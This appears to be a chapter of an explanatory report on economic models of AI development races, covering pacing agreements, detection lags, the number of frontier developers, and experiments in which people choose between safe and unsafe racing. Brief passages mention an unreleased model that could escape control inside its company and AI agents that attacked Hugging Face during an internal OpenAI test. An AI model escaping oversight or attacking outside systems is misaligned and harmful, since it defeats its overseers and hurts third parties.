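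Two equally advanced firms that would have kept an agreement to pause at the threshold may no longer want one soon after crossing it. Above the threshold, pausing leaves them exposed to the danger while their profits stop growing. At a hazard of 0.9, they would pause only if safety needed less than about 0.12 units of time to catch up. If it needed longer, both would prefer to keep racing and accept the risk.

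Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. If safety advanced at 0.8 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs for a constant hazard would fall from 0.5 and 1.0 to 0.2 and 0.4, because firms would give up less growth by pacing. The benefit is smaller if the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, because racing firms would also stay closer to it and run less risk.

The hazard still has to be very high by ordinary standards. If racing would raise the annual growth rate of profits by 20 percentage points, two firms that cared only about profit would need to face roughly an 18% chance of disaster a year before they preferred to pace. Fast-growing AI companies might well give up more growth than that by pacing. The people who run them may also care about the harm to everyone else, or about their own lives, which Fudenberg and Koh note would make pacing easier to support. The model therefore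 best describes what the profit motive alone can achieve, which may be little until the danger is extreme.

### How long a breach stays hidden

So far each firm has been able to see immediately what the other is doing. In the repeated dilemma, a firm that raced gained 14 before its rival responded and lost 15 in every later round. If its racing stays hidden for L rounds, it collects the 14 in each of them. To deter it, its discount factor δ has to satisfy

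δᴸ ≥ 14/29, or about 0.48.

With a detection lag of four rounds, a firm therefore needs a factor of at least 0.83 to keep the agreement. A firm with a factor of 0.95 would keep it even with a lag of 14 rounds. But if that firm also thought each round had a 25% chance of being the last that mattered, it would cheat if the lag were longer than two rounds.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* defines the lag as the time between developing a model and deploying it. A rival sees the model only when it is deployed, which is also when the model begins to earn money and create danger. A firm that races secretly for a time L builds a lead of (1 − g)L. The rival starts racing too when it finds out, but it cannot close the gap.

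Pacing survives if this deviation is worth no more than the 0.4 from pacing. At a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9, the value of cheating is

B(L) = (1 − e^(−2.4L))/2.4 + e^(−2.4L)/2.9.

The 2.4 is the discount rate plus the hazard, minus profit growth of 1.5 while the rival is still pacing. The 2.9 is calculated the same way, but with profit growth of 1 because both firms are racing. Cheating is worth 0.345 with no lag. Its value rises to 0.4 at a lag of about 0.61, which gives the cheat a lead of 0.30 and 36% more profit than if the firms were level. If the lag is any longer, the firms cannot sustain pacing.

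The same calculation gives the longest tolerable lag at other hazards:

| Constant hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Any |

Patience helps as well. Halving the discount rate to 1.5 raises the longest lag at a hazard of 0.9 to about 1.4.

These lags are hard to translate into months. If a unit of time is a year, 0.61 is about seven months, but a discount rate of 3 then means that firms value next year's profit at only 5% of this year's. If a unit is ten years, the discounting looks more normal and the lag is six years, but racing increases profits by only about 10% a year. The discount rate must exceed profit growth to keep a firm's value finite, so the model fits a booming industry poorly. The table's overall pattern, that rivals must discover a breach sooner when the hazard is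 lower, is more trustworthy than any single figure.

### The models that rivals cannot see

Developers typically use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them to the public. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before its release, and that outside testers had GPT-5 for three weeks. Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026 and announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April. Outsiders learned of it sooner only because a badly configured website exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents in late March (The Decoder, *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"*, 2026).

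If the unit of time is a year, six weeks is a lag of about 0.12. With that lag, pacing would hold at a hazard of 0.7 but not at 0.6. The real lag would be longer than six weeks if the agreement limited training, because a company has to train a model before its staff can use it.

The lag may grow, because Delaney and colleagues expect companies to become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, since a release would help their competitors. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question expected laboratories to keep such models to themselves, and only 20% expected a public release. One described how a company could train a large model, never release it, and sell cheaper models trained to imitate it. Rivals who tested the cheaper models would learn little about how capable the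 large one was.

By November 2026 some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to keep future frontier models in-house for safety, or to stop training them altogether. The unreleased models were already far more capable than the public ones, according to an Axios report relayed in Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) adds that some might never reach the public, though neither company had announced a general halt to releases. Withholding a dangerous model may protect the public from misuse, but it also deprives rivals of a release that would show them how far the company has got. Keeping models in-house could therefore make an agreement on the speed of development harder to sustain.

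Fudenberg and Koh's calculation leaves out two effects of hidden models. They assume that a firm gains nothing from a system until it deploys it, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that competition gives companies strong reasons to use their most capable systems internally, including for AI research. A secret lead could therefore grow faster than they assume. The danger also starts earlier, because an unreleased model can escape control inside the company. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe. This earlier danger might deter a cheating firm that recognised it, but it would also expose the honest firm to a risk it could not see.

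As one remedy, the two economists suggest that firms commit to revealing internal progress before deployment, for instance through embedded evaluators. METR already had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the first half of 2026, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). But the resulting public report, which covered February and March, came out on 19 May. A report that slow would have reached rivals only after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. California's law on frontier AI and New York's RAISE Act both provide for reports on the risks of internal use, but the usual interval is three months and companies may redact what they publish. To support a limit on speed, an evaluator would have to alert rivals within days or weeks.

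Companies can also publish their own figures. Altman wrote on 22 November that OpenAI was providing "a lot of transparency into our pretraining progress" and hoped for common limits, in a post reproduced by Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026). Such disclosures could shorten the lag if they continued and outsiders could check them, but outsiders can learn little from a single disclosure about what a company will be training six months later.

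### Waiting for the other firm to stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed that he would prefer it, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026) and ask why two firms that both want to stop might still carry on.

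In this model, a firm that stops can never resume. Only further development creates danger, so the danger ends once both firms have stopped, and both keep earning money from what they have already built. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither will push the technology past a certain level. At that level, a firm would want to stop even if its rival had already stopped there, so either can stop first, knowing that the other will follow.

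Even when perfect information lets both firms stop together, they may stop dangerously late. In one example, progress raises a firm's profit at a rate of 0.3 by enlarging the market and a further 0.5 by taking customers from an equally advanced rival. The hazard starts at 0.2 and rises as the technology advances. If the firms weren't competing for each other's customers, they would stop when the hazard reached 0.3, by which time the chance of disaster would be 22%. With that competition, they could continue until the hazard reached 0.8, when the chance would be 78%.

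Slow detection can keep the firms from stopping at all. In the paper's main numerical example, suppose the technology is already at the ceiling and the hazard is 1. If a firm takes more than 15 units of time on average to learn that its rival has stopped, racing for ever becomes an equilibrium, although stopping together also remains one. With a lag of 15, there is only a one in 16 chance that the news arrives before a disaster. That chance is just enough to make stopping first worthwhile, because a safe future is worth 10 and a race only 1.2. These firms can tolerate far longer lags than the firms in the later paper because they are patient (their discount rate is 0.1).

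Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops, whatever the danger. If news takes two units of time on average, the outcomes are as follows:

| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Both race until disaster |
| 9% to 17% | Both race, or willing firms stop together at once |
| Above 17% | Willing firms probably stop |

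The "probably" in the last row depends on how much trust there is. If trust is at a 50% chance, two willing firms would both end up racing forever in at most 4% of cases.

The percentages are low because a firm that stops alone loses only about 0.4, while a firm whose rival also stops gains close to 10. A company that expected to lose its whole business by stopping alone would need far more trust in its rival.

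Faster news about whether a rival has stopped can make racing more likely before it makes it less likely. When news travels slowly, a firm might as well stop on the agreed date, since waiting for proof that its rival has stopped would mean a long and dangerous delay. Faster news makes waiting less dangerous, but if both firms wait, neither stops. In the same example, two firms that each see an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop could stop together if news took three units of time. If it took one unit, they would always race. If it took half a unit, they would probably stop, because one firm could risk stopping first when its rival would find out so quickly.

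A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore undermine a fragile agreement, at least in theory. The result depends on two assumptions: firms are nearly certain their rivals will never stop, and the only evidence they can receive is confirmation that a rival has stopped. Still, it suggests that companies should agree on what each will do on a given date, instead of each waiting for proof of the other's restraint before acting.

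### What the two firms have to know

In both papers, the firms know and agree on how the hazard rises as the technology advances. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, they also know exactly where the safety threshold is. In a real agreement, someone would have to decide where to set it. The safeguards that OpenAI wants developers to show before passing each level of capability resemble the model's threshold, but companies may disagree about which safeguards are adequate. A developer that judged its own safeguards generously would believe it was holding back, while a rival would think it was racing and race too.

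Whether fear of disaster restrains firms also depends on how the risk changes as they advance. In one version of the model in *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that the risk of collapse persists after everyone has stopped. Firms then stop only if going further would increase the risk quickly enough. A severe risk that is no longer growing does not restrain them, and raising the risk by the same amount at every level of progress makes them race for longer, because they have less of a future to protect. Companies that think disaster is likely whatever they do might therefore see little point in restraint.

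Neither model explains how firms already racing would switch to pacing. Even at a hazard above 1.0, only a firm that is ahead can avoid the danger by slowing down. If two firms are level and one slows down, the other takes the lead and the danger is the same. When capabilities are hidden until deployment, racing together remains an equilibrium at every hazard for firms that start level. They would have to switch together, and each would need to expect the other to do so.

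With more than two firms, the ceiling in *Racing to Ruin* still holds as long as every firm immediately sees when another stops. The last firm still racing would want to stop, the second-to-last firm knows this, and the same reasoning extends back to the first firm to stop. This reasoning is less certain if each additional firm near the frontier adds to the danger. By stopping, a firm would then make the race safer for the others, and Fudenberg and Koh conjecture that this might encourage them to continue.

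## How the number of frontier developers changes the odds

Most of the examples so far have had two firms, but an agreement on AI would need more. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, counted four big laboratories that endorsed a slower pace on 12 September, and six companies signed the White House Accord later that month. Each additional company makes restraint harder to sustain because it reduces what each member gains from cooperating, adds another partner who might cheat, makes a cheat harder to identify, and leads each company to take into account a smaller share of the danger it creates.

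### What another member costs

A price cartel shows the effect on the payoffs most simply. Suppose N equal firms share a monopoly profit of 100 in every round, so each gets 100/N. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole 100 once, and the price war that follows leaves nobody with any profit. If δ is the discount factor, keeping the agreement is worth (100/N)/(1 − δ), which is at least 100 when

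δ ≥ 1 − 1/N.

Each new member reduces everyone's share, while the reward for cheating stays at 100. The table also includes two other effects, assuming that a firm is 90% sure that each partner will comply, that the partners decide independently, and that each honest firm has a 5% chance per round of appearing to cheat.

| Firms in the agreement | Discount factor required | Chance that all the others comply | Chance of a false alarm in a round |
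|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 90% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 81% | 14% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 73% | 19% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 66% | 23% |
| 6 | 0.83 | 59% | 26% |

In an earlier example, a firm that saw a 25% chance of each generation of models being the last that mattered behaved as if its discount factor were 0.71. By the cartel's formula, that is high enough to sustain an agreement among three firms but not among four. The thresholds won't be exactly the same for AI developers, because a developer that cheats would rarely take the whole market and its rivals would still earn something while racing.

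The last row applies to the six signatories of the Accord, since each has five partners. One firm in the earlier examples had to be 87% sure that its single rival would hold back before it would do the same. With five partners, it would have to be about 97% sure of each, assuming that they decide independently and that even one of them racing would do it as much harm as that rival would. But real companies watch one another, so a few early signs of compliance could raise confidence in the whole group, and one suspected breach could destroy it.

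Suppose chip sales figures show that one signatory is using more computing power than the agreement allows. If only two firms signed, the honest one knows who cheated, but if six signed, an honest firm has five suspects, and retaliating by racing also punishes four companies that may have done nothing wrong. A larger group therefore needs evidence about each member and penalties it can aim at one firm.

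In Gan's model, racing developers become less willing to delay as their number grows. A developer accepts another month's delay only if it reduces the hazard by at least 5.0% when there are two developers, 8.3% when there are three and 10.6% when there are four. The chance of disaster rises from 53% with two developers to 75% with three and 81% with four.

These figures assume that the total danger at a given speed is the same however many developers there are, so each newcomer reduces each existing developer's share of it. Gan also tries the opposite assumption, that each developer adds its own fixed danger. Under that assumption, the incentive to race is strongest with three developers and slightly weaker with four or five. Each developer may slow down when another joins, but the total risk still rises in every case he calculated, up to five developers.

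The number of developers also affects whether others slow down when one does. In Gan's model, if one of two developers slows down slightly, the other always slows down a little too. With three developers, this happens only if the prize is worth more than three times a developer's ordinary business. The threshold rises to eight times with four developers and 15 times with five. Below these thresholds, the others speed up.

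### A leader with someone close behind

The best-known model of a crowded AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random from between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

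Success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the teams' *enmity*. At an enmity of 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone's capability is public, the leader is 0.2 ahead of the second team, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the second team can win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.4. It will try, because its expected payoff would be almost 0.4, compared with 0.3 (half of 0.6) if it let the leader win. If the leader instead drops to 0.4, the second team can get no more than 0.2 by overtaking, which is also what it gets by losing. The leader can therefore stop cutting safety at 0.4 and win the race, with a 60% chance of disaster.

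In general, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead and *e* is the enmity. If its lead is at least as large as the enmity, it chooses full safety. It gives up just enough safety that overtaking it isn't worth the risk.

The number of teams does not appear in that formula. It matters because more random draws put the best two closer together. If µ is 2, the average lead is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. The formulas in the report give these chances of disaster for µ = 2:

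| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Lower enmity always reduces the danger, because losing hurts less. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) shows that the danger can fall in the same way if every team pledges to give away much of its profit if it wins.

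Adding teams nearly always increases the danger. The exception can occur when teams know only their own capability. Weak teams then take the most risk, but in a large group the winner is unlikely to be weak. If capability also matters much more than haste, this effect can outweigh the added danger. At an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 4, the chance of disaster falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five. Armstrong and colleagues still advise encouraging groups to merge. They don't recommend splitting teams up, because the new teams would have to forget what they knew about each other.

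The result about knowledge is harder to reconcile with the proposals of 2026, which depend on developers learning more about one another. In the model, teams are safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. But the model does not include verifiable agreements, and Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach an agreement. An agreement needs evidence of compliance, which a trusted evaluator could provide without revealing developers' capabilities, unless the agreement limited capability itself.

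The model may understate the danger from a large field because it includes only disasters caused by the winner's AI. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking part in a test inside OpenAI, so a developer can endanger others before it has won anything. But in the model, the number of developers can be a misleading measure of risk. A sixth company doesn't change the leader's choice if everyone knows it is two years behind, and two companies that are level will take great risks even if there are no others.

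### Racing for a prize not worth having

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the number of developers from a different starting point. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of doom but delays AGI. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry devotes more of them to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

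Once their number passes a critical level, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda, one of the three economists, explained in an article by her university, UChicago Harris (2026), that a disaster would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

Suppose five firms have equal chances of winning the race to build an advanced AI. The resulting AI has a 40% chance of causing a disaster in which each firm loses 100. Otherwise, the winner gains 50. The expected value of winning is 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 100, or −10. A firm that withdraws still faces the disaster, so it expects −40 if the risk doesn't change. A firm that stays in expects −34 because it keeps its one in five chance of the gain. Withdrawing makes sense only if it would bring the risk below 34%, and one firm among five may doubt that it can lower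 the risk that much.

All five would much rather stop together and get 0. But if four stopped, the fifth could take its time. Once it got the risk below one in three, the prize would be worth pursuing again, and the developer would be tempted to carry on alone. In this example, having more developers makes an agreement more valuable to its members without removing the temptation to break it.

Two firms can also end up in such a race, under conditions that *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls a "suicide region". Having fewer developers would therefore not be enough if the remaining ones believed the winner would take everything.

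In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, companies have a selfish reason to ask for regulation, because common limits relieve them of the pressure to sacrifice safety. A company with this motive can still be sincere in asking. OpenAI's statement of 30 November fits this explanation. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, the company wanted common standards so that developers that take longer over safety don't lose out to faster ones.

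In the model, extra resources always bring AGI sooner, and they also make it more dangerous once the number of firms passes a critical level. With fewer firms, more computing power or money for each can make AGI safer, because the firms spend part of it on safety. Dziuda therefore favours both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. A cap on computing power, which many proposals include, would suit an industry with many firms better than one with few.

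### Two, three and four firms in experiments

Economists have tested how group size affects restraint by paying people to run imaginary firms. In the most common version, each participant repeatedly chooses how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Like cartel members, participants are tempted to produce more than is best for the group, but they usually cannot talk, so they can coordinate only through their production choices.

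Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, ran experimental markets with two to five firms. Pairs showed some restraint in how much they produced. Groups of three produced about as much as in the one-round Nash equilibrium, and groups of four or five never colluded and often produced more than that. Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018), in *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, combined earlier results with two experiments of their own, which had 368 participants. They found that collusion falls when the number of firms rises from two to three, and again from three to four.

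More practice does not seem to help larger groups cooperate. When Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran markets for 1,200 rounds, firms in two-firm markets slowly learned to hold back, but none of the four-firm markets did so permanently.

It is less clear whether the number itself causes this, because the payoffs also change as firms are added. Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2021), in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, point out that in the usual design with two firms, joint restraint earned each firm 32 more than the Nash equilibrium, and cheating would have earned the cheater another 36. With four firms the figures were 144 and 225, so the gain from cheating was larger relative to the gain from restraint.

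They then changed how strongly each firm's price depended on its rivals' output, so that these rewards were the same for two, three or four firms. Average output and profit no longer depended on the number of firms, but pairs' choices still varied more than those of larger groups, with more near full cooperation and more near all-out competition. Hanaki and Masiliūnas describe a similar result from an experiment in which people paid into a common fund. Groups of ten contributed less than groups of four, but not when the researchers kept the return on each contribution the same.

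This is fairly good news for AI developers, because they can't easily change how many of them there are, but penalties and shared profits can change what each one gains by cheating. However, the four-firm markets in this experiment had only 20 rounds and no secret moves, so the result does not show that larger groups would detect a breach as well as smaller ones.

Talking also helps. In *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, Fonseca and Normann (2012) compared markets in which participants could and could not communicate, and found that communication raised profits whatever the number of firms. The heads of AI companies can talk, at least in public. Communication may be one reason why group size seems to matter less for real cartels, whose members meet and negotiate, than for silent groups of strangers. Among the 81 international cartels in Levenstein and Suslow's study, the number of members had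 no statistically significant effect on how long a cartel lasted. But firms that expected an agreement to fail presumably never formed a cartel, so the study doesn't show how many large groups gave up at the start.

### What a smaller field would cost

If two developers are easier to restrain than six, mergers could improve safety, but the merged companies could also charge more, and customers would have fewer alternatives if they disliked how a company behaved. Dziuda acknowledges that competition often benefits consumers and encourages innovation. Her claim is about a race with an enormous reward for being first, and the commercial leads of 2026 have mostly been worth less than that.

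With fewer developers, outsiders would also have fewer ways to check what each one tells them. METR lowered its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration when it included other companies' models, a comparison it could not have made with only one developer. Developers that work separately may also notice different flaws. If each of three developers independently had a 30% chance of missing a serious problem, all three would miss it less than 3% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because companies that use similar methods and hire from each other are likely to miss some of the same problems.

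A single merged developer would at least take into account all the danger to its own business. But it would still ignore most of the harm to the public, and it would lack a more careful rival to counter its errors of judgement.

Some new developers could make the field safer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a government-backed developer that put safety before speed could improve the outcome, partly because private competitors would become more careful in response. This depends on the new developer staying cautious after it begins to fall behind.

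Having few firms doesn't guarantee an agreement either, particularly if they are unequal. In the price cartel, a firm with a share *s* of the profit keeps the agreement only if its discount factor is at least 1 − *s*. If two firms split the profit 80 to 20, the small one needs a factor of 0.80, as much patience as each firm in a cartel of five equal firms. An even split would lower the requirement to 0.50, but the large firm's share would fall from 80% to 50%, and it may prefer no agreement.

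The calculation assumes that the small firm could serve the whole market if it cheated. An AI developer with few chips could not, so a small member is less of a threat to the agreement, though it could still object to the terms. A leader would want computing limits proportional to what each company already has, which would preserve its lead, while a laggard would want a fixed ceiling that lets it catch up, and each can present its version as the fair one.

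### The companies outside the agreement

An agreement among the leading developers can also fail because of companies that did not sign it. Suppose the leaders all slow to half speed while a follower four months behind, the current lag of the best open-weight models, continues at full speed. The follower catches up after eight months. The leaders must then speed up, bring it into the agreement or let it take the lead.

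Followers may depend on the leaders more than this suggests. They learn from published methods and from the leaders' models, so they would probably slow down too. If the follower dropped to three-quarters of its usual speed, it would need 16 months to catch up. Nobody knows how much of a follower's progress comes from imitation, so companies considering an agreement can't be sure how long it would last.

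A successful agreement would also attract newcomers, as a cartel's high prices do, because customers would want better models than the members were willing to release. The main barrier is the cost of entry, since a newcomer needs an enormous number of chips and the leaders have reserved many of them. That keeps out small start-ups but not wealthy technology companies or developers with state support.

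The leading developers could offer to share some of their results with followers that stay out of the race. A company that expects to receive the technology has less reason to spend heavily on a race it will probably lose. But sharing would also bring that company closer to the frontier, making it a more dangerous rival if it later decided to compete.

Admitting every plausible entrant would close the gap, but the larger membership would bring all the problems in the first table. A long agreement needs more members than a short one, because more companies could reach the frontier before it ended. Four or five American developers might be enough for a delay of a few months, but an agreement lasting several years could safely leave out few of the companies with the money to buy chips.

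The voluntary arrangements of 2026 have fewer members. On 3 December the Accord's six signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These deadlines apply only to the signatories, and the obligations themselves give other developers no reason to join. Amodei believes that only a law can secure widespread compliance, UA.News reports. A law would apply to a new American developer as soon as it became large enough to matter, and the existing members would not have to trust it or persuade it to sign. The law could not reach a foreign developer in the same way.

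## How people and language models play AI race games

Players faced no risk of disaster in the experiments on repeated dilemmas and markets. Two studies published in the summer of 2026 used a game closer to AI development, in which players choose between slow, safe work and fast, unsafe work that may make them lose everything they have earned. People chose the unsafe option in more than half of their moves, even when two safe players would have earned over twice as much as two unsafe ones.

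### Why unsafe teams spread

The game comes from a model by Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*. Two teams race over many rounds towards a large prize, and in each round a team plays safe or unsafe. Safe play costs 1, while unsafe play costs nothing and moves a team 1.5 times as fast. The teams also share an income of 4 in each round, in proportion to their speed. If nobody monitors them, a team's payoffs in one round are as follows:

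| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Team plays safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Team plays unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

A team therefore earns more in every round by playing unsafe, whatever its rival does. But it also risks a setback that wipes out all its earnings. This risk is proportional to how often the team plays unsafe, so a team that does so half the time runs half the maximum risk.

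Each team in this model follows a fixed strategy instead of calculating its best response. The strategies are always safe, always unsafe, and conditionally safe, which means starting safe and then copying the rival's last move. Teams tend to imitate others that earn more, so profitable strategies spread through the population.

Suppose the prize is worth 100 and is so close that the income from each round hardly matters. Two safe teams expect 50 each. Two unsafe teams also split the prize, but they finish in two-thirds of the time, so each gets the equivalent of 75 over the same period, before allowing for setbacks. An unsafe team that races a safe one gets the equivalent of 150, and the safe team gets nothing.

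If the maximum risk is 60%, a team gets 60 from unsafe play against a safe rival, 50 if both play safe, 30 if both play unsafe and nothing if it alone plays safe. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. In general, the teams do better jointly by playing safe if the risk is above 1 − 1/*s*, where *s* is the speed of unsafe play. But unsafe play spreads as long as the risk is below 1 − 1/(3*s*). At a speed of 1.5, these limits are 33% and 78%. Between them, imitation leads the teams to an outcome that is worse for all of them.

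With five teams, the lower limit stays at 33% but the upper limit rises to 94%, because a single unsafe team can take the prize from all the others.

The problem can reverse if the prize is far away and the teams care mainly about their income in each round. Without monitoring, conditionally safe teams tend to displace unsafe ones once the risk exceeds 25%, although unsafe play would earn the teams more at risks below 50%. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should sometimes encourage risk-taking. However, they measure welfare by the teams' average payoff, which leaves out harm to the public, so their advice does not suit a technology whose failures could hurt everyone.

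In the original model, any team can compete with any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) found much less unsafe play in networks where a few teams have many competitors and most have few. Arranging the teams in a regular grid made almost no difference. The frontier developers nearly all compete with one another, so the original model probably describes them better.

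### A race for two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a version of this game on people. They recruited 471 participants online, and 340 completed the experiment. Each participant played a company in a "technological race" against one other person. The session took about 20 minutes and paid £2 plus a bonus of up to £5.

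A safe move took a player forward 1 step and an unsafe move 1.5 steps, with the same payoffs per round as in the table above. After each round, the players saw each other's move, progress and accumulated risk. A race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Unlike in the original model, going faster did not end the race sooner.

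The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. If the players tied, each got 50. A random draw then determined whether the winner suffered a setback and lost everything earned in the race. In a race with a maximum risk of 60%, a winner who had made six unsafe moves out of nine had a 40% chance of losing it all. Players who tied faced the same kind of draw, but losing players faced no risk, however many unsafe moves they had made.

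Two players who always play safe expect 59 points each: 50 from the prize and 9 from the rounds. Two who always play unsafe would get 50 + 18 = 68, but only if they avoid a setback. If the maximum risk is *p*, they expect 68(1 − *p*), which is less than 59 if *p* is above about 13%. The researchers used maximum risks of 10%, 60% and 90%. For players who stick to one kind of move throughout, the expected payoffs give these games:

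| Maximum risk | Unsafe against safe | Both safe | Both unsafe | Safe against unsafe | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109 | 59 | 61 | 5 | Deadlock |
| 60% | 49 | 59 | 27 | 5 | Assurance game |
| 90% | 12 | 59 | 7 | 5 | Assurance game |

The game would be a prisoner's dilemma only if the maximum risk were between 13% and about 51%, and none of the groups faced a maximum risk in that range. But players could choose again each round, which restored the temptation to cheat. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays safe, a single unsafe move wins by half a step. At a maximum risk of 60%, that move exposes the winner to a risk of less than 7% and raises the expected payoff from 59 to about 103.

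### What the players responded to

From the second round on, people chose the unsafe move 56% of the time, whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. Before the experiment, the researchers had predicted safer play at 90%. Each person's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, also made no detectable difference to unsafe play, although the researchers had expected it to.

Players in the 10% group chose the unsafe move 64% of the time. The difference from the 60% group is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not after adjusting for age, sex and nationality. The 10% group was also added and tested later, and 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that a lower risk made people less careful.

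After these tests, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. They call these analyses exploratory, because they had not planned them in advance, and they warn that the associations may not be causal. Three patterns stood out:

- **The rival's last move.** If a player had just played safe, an unsafe move by the rival raised the odds of an unsafe reply by about 80%. A player with a 50% chance of playing unsafe would then have a 65% chance.
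- **Position in the race.** If both players had just played safe, being one step further behind would raise the same 50% chance to 57%.
- **The opening move.** A player who began with an unsafe move was somewhat more likely to play unsafe later, which would raise a 50% chance to 55%.

The evidence is strongest for the effect of the rival's move. But the researchers had originally planned a kind of analysis that gives each pair its own general level of unsafe play. In that kind of analysis, the chance of unsafe play rises only from 50% to 57%, and the result just misses statistical significance. Some of the apparent response to rivals may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

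The paper's title overstates the evidence about falling behind. The effect of position is barely significant, and it isn't significant if the analysis leaves out the opening move. Among players who had just played unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed, with those further ahead more likely to play unsafe again. This may be because unsafe moves put people ahead. The evidence on opening moves is even weaker.

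The researchers also extended the evolutionary model with a fourth strategy, which starts unsafe and then copies the rival. With strong imitation, the model predicts that almost all play will be unsafe at maximum risks of 10% and 60%, and almost none at 90%. People's behaviour changed far less sharply. The model resembled it only after the researchers assumed that teams often switch strategies at random and respond weakly to differences in payoffs.

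### From the players to the companies

Only winners can suffer a setback in the experiment, which limits what we can learn from it about AI companies. A player who is sure to lose can make unsafe moves without risk and earn 1.4 points more in each round. People who fell behind may have made unsafe moves because the risk was gone, rather than because they were afraid of losing.

At the highest risk, a player can score more by losing on purpose. Against a rival who always plays unsafe, a player who also always plays unsafe expects about 7 points in a nine-round race. A player who plays safe once and then unsafe stays half a step behind, avoids the setback and keeps about 17 points. Coming second would not protect a real developer from a shared disaster like the one in Gan's model.

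The small stakes could distort the results in either direction. People may gamble with a £2 prize but be careful with a business worth billions. But a company that expects to run out of money if it falls behind may take risks that a participant with little to lose would find pointless. A company's board also has more time to think than a participant does, and its members may disagree.

Players also saw every unsafe move immediately, so the experiment had none of the detection lags or false alarms that AI developers would face.

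The tendency to answer an unsafe move with another seems the finding most likely to apply to companies, because people in ordinary repeated dilemmas also often copy their partner's last move. Other experiments also give some support to the effect of falling behind. Fernández Domingos and Han cite studies of contests in which people took more risks when they had little chance of winning. If companies behave similarly, an agreement that leaves one member far behind gives that member a reason to cheat, and the others may then copy it.

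The players could not talk, promise to play safe or accept a penalty for breaking a promise. The experiment therefore shows how people race when they cannot make an agreement, but gives little evidence about whether they would keep one. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest adding commitments, monitoring and coordinated slowdowns to future versions. Making the disaster hit both players would be just as useful, since players who fell behind could no longer take risks with nothing to lose.

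### The same race between language models

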